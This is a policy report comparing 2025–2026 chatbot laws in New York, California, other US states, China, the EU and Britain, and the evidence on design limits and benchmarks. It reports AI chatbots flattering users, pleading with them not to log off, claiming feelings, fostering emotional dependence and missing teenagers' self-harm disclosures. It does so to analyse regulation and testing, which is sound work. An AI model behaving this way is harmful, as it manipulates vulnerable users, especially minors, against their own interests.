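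The attorney general enforces the act and can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order an operator to stop, compensate users, surrender its profits, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The act does not specify whether each message, user or feature counts as a violation. For one unlawful feature shown to 1,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 if a court counted features and $25 million if it counted users. An operator cannot use its terms of service to make users give up these protections.

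### California's first law and its replacement for minors

California's first chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and leaves a chatbot's manner largely alone. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which is a narrower definition than New York's but does not require a company to market its product as a companion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises the main duties:

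- For all users, operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services.
- They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- When they know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that it is AI, and by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.
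- They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 allows a chatbot to tell a 15-year-old that it is lonely, praise every message and plead with them to stay longer. Unlike New York's new act, the law lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

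Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California's second law, SB 1119, replaces the three duties towards known minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most new duties starting on 1 July. Operators must then either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, so California, like New York, will no longer let companies rely on not knowing a user's age.

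The age check will often happen outside the chatbot. Another California law requires operating systems to record a user's age when an account is set up and to pass apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. If someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator may not receive this bracket and must then meet a separate standard. The state's draft regulations would accept facial age estimation or an identity document, but not a user's own statement. An operator that excludes minors must check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other new duties.

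Companies that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one, publish a child safety policy and turn off memory between conversations by default. If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, they have to alert a parent linked to the child's account or else offer the child direct contact with a crisis line. They must also undergo independent audits, whose reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

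The committee's analysis of the June 2026 version lists default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change. It also lists fines of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Legislators amended the bill again in August, so the final figures may differ. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package Newsom signed kept some limit on sessions.

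The June version also included a definition of sycophancy: validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It barred only "excessively" sycophantic replies, those likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decisions. A chatbot that opens every answer to a 15-year-old with "Great question!" could well violate New York's ban on flattery. Under the June version, someone would also have to show that the compliment's main purpose or effect was to increase engagement, and that it was likely to substantially impair the child's autonomy or decisions.

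### What the other states share

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by the start of September, before New York and California added their stricter rules. New York, California and Hawaii already had laws in force. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. JCOTS counted sixteen states with new chatbot laws in 2026 alone, probably because it included laws on other subjects, such as therapy chatbots.

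All twelve laws require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI system, and all require a protocol for suicidal thoughts. Beyond that, the laws diverge most over three questions:

| Question | Common answer | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots are covered? | Human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any that simulate human conversation |
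| When do the rules for minors apply? | When the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | Colorado requires reasonable efforts to estimate age; Georgia does so where sexual content makes the risk high enough |
| What must a provider do about manipulation and dependence? | Take "reasonable measures" to prevent them | Connecticut bars offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably behave in listed harmful ways |

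The rules for minors in these states generally cover engagement rewards, such as points for returning, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. New York's twelve features do not include engagement rewards. Rhode Island's law has no special rules for minors.

Connecticut's law is stricter because it concerns what a chatbot is capable of doing. A company that takes reasonable measures can still break the law if it should have foreseen that its chatbot might behave in a forbidden way. Newsom vetoed a similar California bill in 2025 and promised to work on another that would let young people use AI safely.

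Colorado requires reasonable measures against replies that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". A chatbot that says "I can't manage without you" clearly simulates dependence, but one that a teenager comes to rely on for excellent nightly advice may create dependence without simulating it. The Colorado attorney general's draft rules, published in August 2026, matter for such cases because they would judge a company by whether effective safeguards were available and by how well it tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records.

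These laws protect adults much less than minors. Washington comes closest to restricting how a chatbot behaves towards adults, because it requires providers to prevent the chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user. Several other states apply that rule only when the user is a minor.

### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services restrict emotional design for adults as well as minors. The measures apply to services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Providers may not induce emotional dependence in users, must remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and must let them leave easily. Providers must also carry out safety assessments.

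China also bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, such as an AI girlfriend or an AI mother. This ban restricts the role a chatbot plays, whereas New York restricts both roles and individual statements. China's ban would not cover a virtual classmate, but in New York the same character would violate parts (a) and (b) if it presented itself as a human friend.

The rules on reminders and exits are easy to state precisely. China's ban on inducing dependence is harder to apply because dependence may take months to appear and two users of the same chatbot may react differently. A single affectionate message is therefore weaker grounds for finding a violation in China than in New York, where the message can be unlawful even if it affects no one.

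### The European Union's proposal

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* covers both chatbots and social media, and would prevent children under 15 from opening social media accounts on their own. It sets no equivalent minimum age for chatbots, although some younger children already use them for emotional support. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) cites a survey of French children in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

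Article 14 instead limits how chatbots behave. Its central duty, quoted in Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), is to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. The duties are the same for both, so a company would not reduce its duties by calling its companion an assistant.

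The word "likely" means a regulator could act before a child became dependent. The provider would have to predict the effect before release and monitor the product afterwards, although very small and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. Article 14 does not ban comfort or warmth, and Roeingh points out that it leaves open where expected attachment ends and dependency begins. It also doesn't expressly cover model training, which produces much of the agreeable manner.

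The second part of Article 14 bars a chatbot, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations. Unlike New York's rule, it covers every kind of information, from a favourite song to a panic attack. It allows reuse where necessary for safety, so a chatbot in the EU could ask a teenager about last night's suicidal message, which New York's text appears to forbid.

The proposal would also limit how chatbots reach children through other products. A social network, video platform or game could not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Article 9 contains a more detailed ban on rewards and pressure to return, which applies to social media and video platforms.

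According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, the protections apply, as in New York, unless the provider has shown through age assurance that the user is over 18. An adult whose age has not been checked would therefore get the minors' version. The authorities that enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would supervise chatbots. The AI Act already prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative practices whatever the user's age, but its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

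The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on the proposal's text, and can change or reject any of it. In December 2026 organisations were still sending the Commission comments. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports covering companion and general chatbots together, but asks for clearer definitions and independent checks that the protections work.

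### Plans in Britain and in the US Congress

The British government plans to concentrate on sexual and intimate features. It would age-gate chatbots that simulate sexual relationships and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on other chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* (2026). Nobody has yet defined an intimate functionality. The term could cover only sexual role play, or also a chatbot telling a teenager it loves them.

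A government progress statement describes the first step more narrowly. According to the law firm CMS, chatbots would have to keep children away from features designed specifically for sexually explicit interaction, and check users' ages effectively. Teenagers could still use mainstream chatbots. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible, has said wider measures will follow. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, a review from August 2026, still lists the British restrictions as proposals.

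The U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act* (2025) would, as introduced, prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill before sending it to the full Senate. By late October, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. A House bill is closer to the states' laws. According to the Office of Rep. Balint's *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, it would keep minors away from chatbots with addictive design features and fund research into their effects on mental health.

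### One message under each regime

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that it is time to log off, and the chatbot replies, "I missed you. You said you were lonely yesterday. Don't go yet." The app is a general-purpose assistant with memory, and the conversation has no sexual content or sign of a crisis. The table compares a 15-year-old user with an adult user, assuming the operator knows each user's age. The "probable" and "possible" entries are interpretations of wording that no court has yet tested.

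| Regime | Sent to a 15-year-old | Sent to an adult |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | Unlawful on several grounds | Lawful under the new act |
| California, SB 243 | Lawful, with AI disclosure and break reminders | Lawful, with disclosure if the user could be misled |
| California, Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Memory of yesterday off by default; the plea to stay probably unlawful | Lawful |
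| Colorado, from 2027 | Possible violation if reasonable measures would have prevented it | Lawful, with AI disclosure |
| China | Possible violation, especially if such replies are routine or hinder leaving | The same |
| EU proposal | Reuse of yesterday's remark barred; the rest depends on likely dependence | Outside the KIDS Act |
| UK plan | Unclear until the government defines "intimate" | Outside the plan |
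| GUARD Act, as introduced | Companion barred altogether, if the assistant counts as one | Lawful |

The answer is clearest under New York's act, because each of the three sentences breaks a different part of it and would be unlawful on its own. "I missed you" suggests a human emotion, which part (a) forbids, and implies a personal relationship, which part (b) forbids. "You said you were lonely yesterday" breaks part (f) by using information about the teenager's well-being from an earlier session, and part (e) by raising an emotion the teenager had not mentioned that evening. "Don't go yet" breaks part (c) because it is an emotional appeal.

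Adam's Law deals most directly with the second and third sentences. It turns off memory between conversations by default for children, so the chatbot would normally have no access to yesterday's remark. The June version also barred chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks, which fits "Don't go yet" fairly well. It is less clear whether that version covered "I missed you". It barred chatbots from claiming to be sentient, conscious or human, but a company could argue that the phrase is only a figure of speech.

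The sentence about yesterday is the easiest to judge under the EU proposal. Reminding a lonely teenager of their loneliness to prolong a chat is not necessary for safety, so the exception would not apply. For the other two sentences, a regulator would have to consider how the product usually behaves. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers that a child was lonely, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. Each message may be harmless on its own, but weeks of them may lead the child to rely on the companion.

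China's measures could also apply to the adult's case. "Don't go yet" does not physically prevent anyone from leaving, and one such message is weak evidence of inducing dependence. An app that answered every goodbye this way, or made users click through more pleas to reach the exit button, would be easier to act against. China's ban on virtual partners and relatives would not apply to either user, because the assistant plays neither role.

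If the operator has never checked the adult's age, the message becomes unlawful in New York, and the EU proposal would treat the adult as a minor. Under Adam's Law, an operator that has not determined a user's age must apply the children's protections, so a 40-year-old could also lose the chatbot's memory of the previous day's conversation. SB 243 would still allow the message, because its rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor.

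## How are limits built into a chatbot, and do they change what happens to users?

Developers can build a limit into the app, the standing instructions or the model itself. There is good evidence that such limits change what a chatbot writes, but much less that they leave users better off. Researchers have run trials lasting several weeks on only three kinds of limit: less warmth, less sycophancy and no memory.

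### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A reminder is the easiest limit to build. The app can show a fixed notice at the start of a session and again at set intervals, or the developer can instruct the model to include the reminder in its replies. A fixed notice appears reliably but does not change with what the user has just written. A model can fit the reminder to the conversation but may leave it out.

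Many of the new laws require reminders, but no published trial seems to have tested whether reminders reduce attachment or dependence. Supporters assume that people forget they are talking to a chatbot. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, rather than a single disclosure at the start.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, criticised mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human in an opinion paper of February 2026. They think the reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Laestadius told reporters that the evidence does not support the idea that remembering a chatbot is not human would stop people from getting attached, The Independent reports.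 Some people may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not tease them or turn a whole school against them, so a reminder would only repeat what attracted them. The researchers also warn that reminders could distress people who are already isolated, presumably by pointing out that they are not talking to a person.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) adds that repeated notices might reduce the comfort of people who are getting real support. These predictions of harm are as untested as the predictions of benefit. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that a carefully worded and timed reminder could help in some contexts.

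Reminders might be better at correcting false beliefs than at reducing attachment. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model made people somewhat more likely to think that AI is conscious. The reminder "You are talking to an AI" does not contradict that belief, because a person can know that a chatbot is a program and still think it has feelings. A notice explaining that the program does nothing between messages would be more relevant to someone like Dana, who has just read "I missed you". An operator could randomly assign users to one of the two wordings and compare the groups after a month.

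### Break prompts and time caps

Users can dismiss a break prompt, which appears after a period of continuous use, but a time cap ends their access. ChatGPT has had break prompts since 2025, and parents can block a teenager's access during set "Quiet Hours", according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026).

No published trial seems to have measured how break prompts or daily time caps affect chatbot users. OpenAI introduced its break prompts alongside retraining and other changes, and has given no separate figure for their effect. The closest evidence is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which loneliness fell slightly. But those participants gave up AI completely and had used it mostly for work, so a cap of an hour a day might have made no difference to many of them.

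Caps on use make most sense if companions are habit-forming, but the evidence suggests they are not for people who did not choose to use one. De Freitas notes that four weeks after the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano, the word games given to the comparison group had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People who download a companion because they are lonely may respond differently.

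A second reason for caps is that safeguards can weaken during long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2025. That October, it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, so this reason is less pressing for ChatGPT than it was. Dangerous replies can also come early in a conversation. In a test described below, GPT-4o often missed a teenager's disclosure of self-harm in the second and third messages, long before any break prompt would have appeared.

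Users can dismiss a prompt or open another app. A strict cap on time is harder to ignore, but it might cut someone off during a crisis, and it counts an hour of algebra the same as an hour of role play. An exception for crises would help only if the system recognised them.

### Restricted memory and earlier disclosures

An operator can restrict a chatbot's memory by not storing past conversations, by storing them without showing them to the model, or by deleting them after a set time. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that none of these would weaken users' attachment much, at least at first.

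The case for keeping some memory is safety. Suppose a 15-year-old writes about suicidal thoughts on Monday and on Tuesday asks for help with a farewell letter to friends. On its own, the second request could come from someone who is moving house. Roeingh's "memory paradox" is that the same record that makes a companion seem to know a child may also reveal that the child is in danger.

OpenAI has tried to separate memory used for safety from memory that makes a chatbot seem like an old friend. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises, so they should not make it seem more like a friend.

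In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, but OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. The tests used simulated high-risk conversations, and no trial has examined whether the summaries prevent self-harm.

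The notes also contain some errors. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note about suicidal thoughts could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as a sign of risk. People who have turned memory off may also not expect ChatGPT to keep any record.

Safety summaries answer most of the objection that restricting a chatbot's memory would make users less safe. A rule can stop a chatbot from using a teenager's past disclosures to seem close to them, but still let it use those disclosures to recognise danger. The EU proposal includes this exception, while New York's act appears not to.

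### Reducing warmth and sycophancy

Developers can make a chatbot less warm or less flattering in three ways:

- **Instructions** take effect within hours and need no new training, but users can often undo them by asking for a different manner.
- **Training** on better examples lasts longer and is harder for users to undo, but it costs more and can change other behaviour.
- **Steering vectors** are also hard for users to undo, but they require access to the model's internal activations, which a companion app that rents another company's model usually lacks.

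Making a chatbot less warm or less sycophantic has the best evidence of any limit. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, less warmth reduced users' attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues found in their trial that less sycophancy left people slightly more satisfied with real-life social contact. Neither change improved emotional wellbeing.

In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for making them feel valued (by 0.73). They rated the two about equally for practical information and new perspectives. A less sycophantic chatbot may therefore be just as informative but feel less supportive, which gives companies a commercial reason not to offer it.

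Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in ordinary use of its assistant Claude, checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic then reported that with new training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in that area, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. If ordinary relationship conversations improved by the same proportion, about one in eight would still contain sycophancy. The figures measure Claude's replies, not whether people made better decisions.

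Developers can also make a chatbot too cold, as the reactions to the coldest model in the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggest, or change it too abruptly. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion during a lonely period. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected, manipulated and something like grief, and ended their dependence by no longer using it at all.

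### Did newer GPT models become less empathetic?

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. They sent the same ten user messages per conversation to three OpenAI models and repeated each conversation five times. A language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six scales, including these four:

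| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Yes |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Yes |
| Keeping suitable boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No |

The gaps between the models were larger at particular moments than the averages show. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis was 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another, in which a lonely retiree gradually comes to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. GPT-5-mini did worse in the conversation about panic attacks, where it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

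Keeman and Keeman conclude that users misread a change in how the models handled risk as a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so it occasionally produced a strikingly perceptive one that people remembered. This is speculation, because no users took part in the study. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, yet nobody campaigned to keep it, which Keeman and Keeman attribute to how few people used it for conversation.

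The protesters may also have been right about a change the study did not measure. Its empathy scale covers recognising and validating emotions. All three models had instructions to be warm, and they scored so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference. No scale covered flattery or expressions of affection, so a chatbot could flatter users less and still score just as well for empathy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o.

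The scoring also has weaknesses, since no clinicians checked it and Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the tool. The finding on crises is more believable than the one on empathy, because the gaps are large and OpenAI's clinicians also judged a GPT-5 model safer than GPT-4o on self-harm. If the crisis finding is right, developers can improve how a chatbot handles a crisis without making it colder, though they need to check whether its advice has become less cautious.

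### Letting people leave

A developer can train or instruct a chatbot to answer a goodbye with a goodbye, and can check its replies for pleas to stay and teasing hints about what the user would miss before the app displays them. The wellness app Flourish already lets users leave without sending them such replies. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people left sooner after a plain goodbye than after a manipulative one.

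That is direct evidence that the limit changes behaviour, but only for a few minutes. No published trial seems to have tracked whether people slept more or used their companion chatbot less in the weeks after it stopped pleading with them.

A rule about farewells would also not cover pressure that comes earlier. In the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions often expressed needs of their own, which made the users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. Another participant suspected that a companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of restarting the chat, but still came to see the silence from the companion's point of view. To cover such messages, a developer would have to limit claims of need throughout the conversation.

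### Passing sensitive conversations to another model

With routing, software checks each message for signs of distress and, if it finds any, passes the conversation to a model that handles such cases better. OpenAI does this when a sensitive conversation begins with one of its less cautious models. It has not published the effect of routing alone, and no trial seems to have tested routing on users.

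Messages that signal a crisis are hard to route accurately because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 50 in every 100,000. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would route 45 messages correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so fewer than one in twenty routed messages would involve a real risk. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer messages but miss more people in danger.

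A false alarm that switches the user to a second model matters less if that model is as pleasant and useful as the first. If it is noticeably colder, someone who mentions a sad film may feel that the chatbot has suddenly withdrawn, and may learn to avoid the words that trigger the switch.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. OpenAI may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The contact could give help that no chatbot can, but the feature protects only people who set it up in advance, and some may confide less in ChatGPT after doing so.

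### What the companies report

OpenAI has published the most detailed before-and-after figures, for an update to GPT-5 in October 2025:

| Measure | Emotional reliance | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that met OpenAI's standards in automated tests, August and October versions | 50% → 97% | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% |
| Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 42% | 52% | 39% |
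| Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use | About 80% | 65% | 65% |

The automated tests show the largest improvement. On emotional reliance, the share of substandard replies fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%, according to the unrounded scores in an OpenAI system card addendum. The clinicians found a drop of 42%. The results may differ partly because the two comparisons start from different models. But OpenAI also used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to track its performance, and a model usually improves most on the standard it was trained to meet. The clinicians' ratings are a better guide, although any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

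OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. None of the three measures shows whether users became less dependent or less suicidal. A chatbot could meet the standard every time by telling lonely users to call a friend, even if none of them did.

OpenAI has since added stricter rules for teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trained the model not to engage in romantic role play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships when users appear to be under 18. The model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships. It did better than its predecessor in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance.

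OpenAI launched a separate product, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. It is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the promised guardrails were not working as OpenAI had described. Elgan argues that the teen version shows OpenAI can switch off harmful features whenever it likes and chooses to leave them on for adults, but these outside tests suggest that switching them off is harder than that.

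Anthropic wrote in a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Claude a moderate risk, with meaningful strengths in safety. Claude is for adults only, but it relied on users to state their own age when the group assessed it in March 2026.

Among companion companies, Character.AI made the most drastic change. Keeman and Keeman recount that it barred under-18s in October 2025, after the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the bankrupt company named a buyer for its app and models. Its chief executive said that safety had remained a priority and that the new owner was committed to upholding the same standards. This is a promise about the buyer's conduct, not evidence of how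 the earlier changes affected users.

### The evidence for each limit

| Limit | Intended mechanism | Direct evidence from users | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that it is not human | Correct a false impression of a person | No trial found | Tells people what they know; may distress isolated users |
| Break prompts and time caps | Interrupt long sessions | No trial found | Users dismiss prompts or switch apps; a cap may interrupt a crisis |
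| No memory between conversations | Make the chatbot seem less like someone who knows the user | Four-week trial: little effect on attachment | Erases earlier warnings of suicide |
| Less warmth | Weaken the bond | Four-week trial: less attachment, no change in mental health | Too cold a manner can hurt; sudden changes can cause grief |
| Less sycophancy | Stop unearned agreement | Three-week trial: slightly more satisfaction with real-life contact | Feels less supportive, so users may prefer a flattering rival |
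| Plain goodbye | Remove pressure to stay | Short experiments: people leave sooner; no long trial found | Misses guilt and neediness earlier in the conversation |
| Routing to another model | Give people in distress safer replies | No trial found | Misses some crises and raises many false alarms |

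## How can anyone tell whether a chatbot has broken a limit?

Anyone can check whether an app shows a required notice. Checking whether a chatbot flatters people is harder, because the same sentence can be flattery in one conversation and fair comment in another. Enforcing a limit on flattery therefore depends on people or programs assessing replies in context, and their assessments often differ.

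### Why the wording is hard to test

To recognise flattery, a grader has to know how much praise the facts justify. For example, they would need to read a user's essay to judge whether "You argue this really well" is flattery. Emotional appeals are also hard to grade, because many are kind. "Your sister would love to hear from you" and "I'd be lonely if you left" both appeal to the user's feelings, but the first encourages the user to call their sister, while the second encourages them to keep chatting.

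The EU proposal's phrase "likely to create emotional dependencies" describes a future effect on people, which nobody can establish from a transcript alone. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one. A list of banned phrases would therefore not be enough.

### Three borderline replies

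Suppose Dana pastes in a job application letter and the chatbot replies, "This is excellent. The second paragraph shows exactly why you fit the job." That is useful feedback if the letter is good. A tester could submit a strong letter and a deliberately weakened copy. If the chatbot called both excellent, that would reveal a habit of flattery, but not whether Dana's letter deserved the compliment.

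Suppose Dana's mother has died, and the chatbot writes, "I'm so sorry. Of course the house feels empty. What was she like?" *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), counts follow-up questions that extend a chat beyond the user's need for information as a way of retaining users. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for validating specific feelings and for staying with a person's distress without rushing to fix it. The reply to Dana could lose marks on *INTIMA* and gain them on *CompanionBench*. It seems acceptable, because it responds to what she wrote and asks for nothing for the chatbot. "Nobody else will understand this as I do" would be different, because it sets the chatbot above Dana's friends.

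In the last case, a user asks for a love story, and a lighthouse keeper in it tells a sailor, "I have loved you since the storm." The chatbot is writing a character's line, as a novelist would, and has not claimed to be in love itself. The case is harder to judge if the user plays the sailor every evening for months. Researchers often exclude role play. *From Reliance to Overreliance* removed 41 of 155 donated transcripts because they consisted entirely of role-played storytelling, and the rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) does not count role play as dependency. This avoids mistaking fiction for real feeling, but it could also leave out conversations like Sewell Setzer's. A tester could instead step out of the story, by mentioning a need to sleep or real thoughts of suicide, and check whether the chatbot carries on in character regardless.

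### How current tests work

The simplest tests use scripted single prompts. INTIMA has 368 of them, on themes such as grief, loneliness and love. Language models wrote the prompts from patterns that the researchers had found in Reddit posts. Each chatbot answers each prompt once, and another model rates how strongly the answer encourages companionship or sets boundaries. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it misses behaviour that develops later in a conversation.

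Researchers test how a chatbot behaves later in a conversation by having a second language model play the user. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used this method for AnthroBench, which tracks 14 human-like behaviours over five exchanges. For most behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the chatbot's opening reply. The researchers also had 1,101 people talk to either a more or a less human-like chatbot, and confirmed that the behaviours influenced how human it seemed.

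Simulated users are imperfect substitutes for real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found them noticeably wordier and more polite. They can also be unusually insistent if researchers tell them to provoke failures, as Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues did in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). Reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of these users put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. The failure rates therefore do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

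A model usually grades the finished conversations, using a rubric that defines the behaviour and may include rules for close cases. Human raters then check a sample. Model graders have biases. Liu and colleagues found that the graders scored chatbots from their own developer about 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, so the team used graders from three developers and corrected for how strict each one was.

| Benchmark | Test | Grader | Main result |
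|---|---|---|---|
| INTIMA, by Kaffee and colleagues | 368 single prompts | One model | Four models from 2025 encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries |
| AnthroBench, by Ibrahim and colleagues | 960 chats of five exchanges | Majority of three models | Four models from 2024 all built relationships with users, most often in chats about friendship |
| CompanionBench, by Liu and colleagues | 500 chats of 20 turns, in both Chinese and English | Three models, adjusted for strictness | 28 models often offered warmth in place of real support |
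| ImpactBench, by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Chats of up to six exchanges, with teenage and adult users | One model | Ten models avoided behaviours that build dependence in 35% of tests |

### What the latest results measure

ImpactBench, published in October 2026, tests the newest models of the four, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its section on emotional dependence lists 12 behaviours to avoid, such as claiming feelings or undermining the user's other relationships. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, avoiding them in 59.7% of tests. In one conversation, a simulated user complained about a sister who gave unwanted advice. Gemini at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but under pressure it described itself as a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

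Some of the low scores may reflect the criteria more than the chatbots' behaviour. Across the ten models, only 1.7% of conversations met the criterion of not inviting further contact. Such a low pass rate may mean that the criterion counts ordinary politeness, such as "Let me know how it goes", as a failure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that another set of criteria, which no model ever passed, may have a similar problem, and they want to audit the rubric before blaming the models.

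CompanionBench measures how well a chatbot supports people, not how attached they become. GPT-4o came second to last in both languages, although thousands of users had protested against its retirement. The benchmark also gives chatbots credit for earning deeper personal disclosure from users, which some limits aim to discourage, so a high score is not evidence that a chatbot complies with such a limit.

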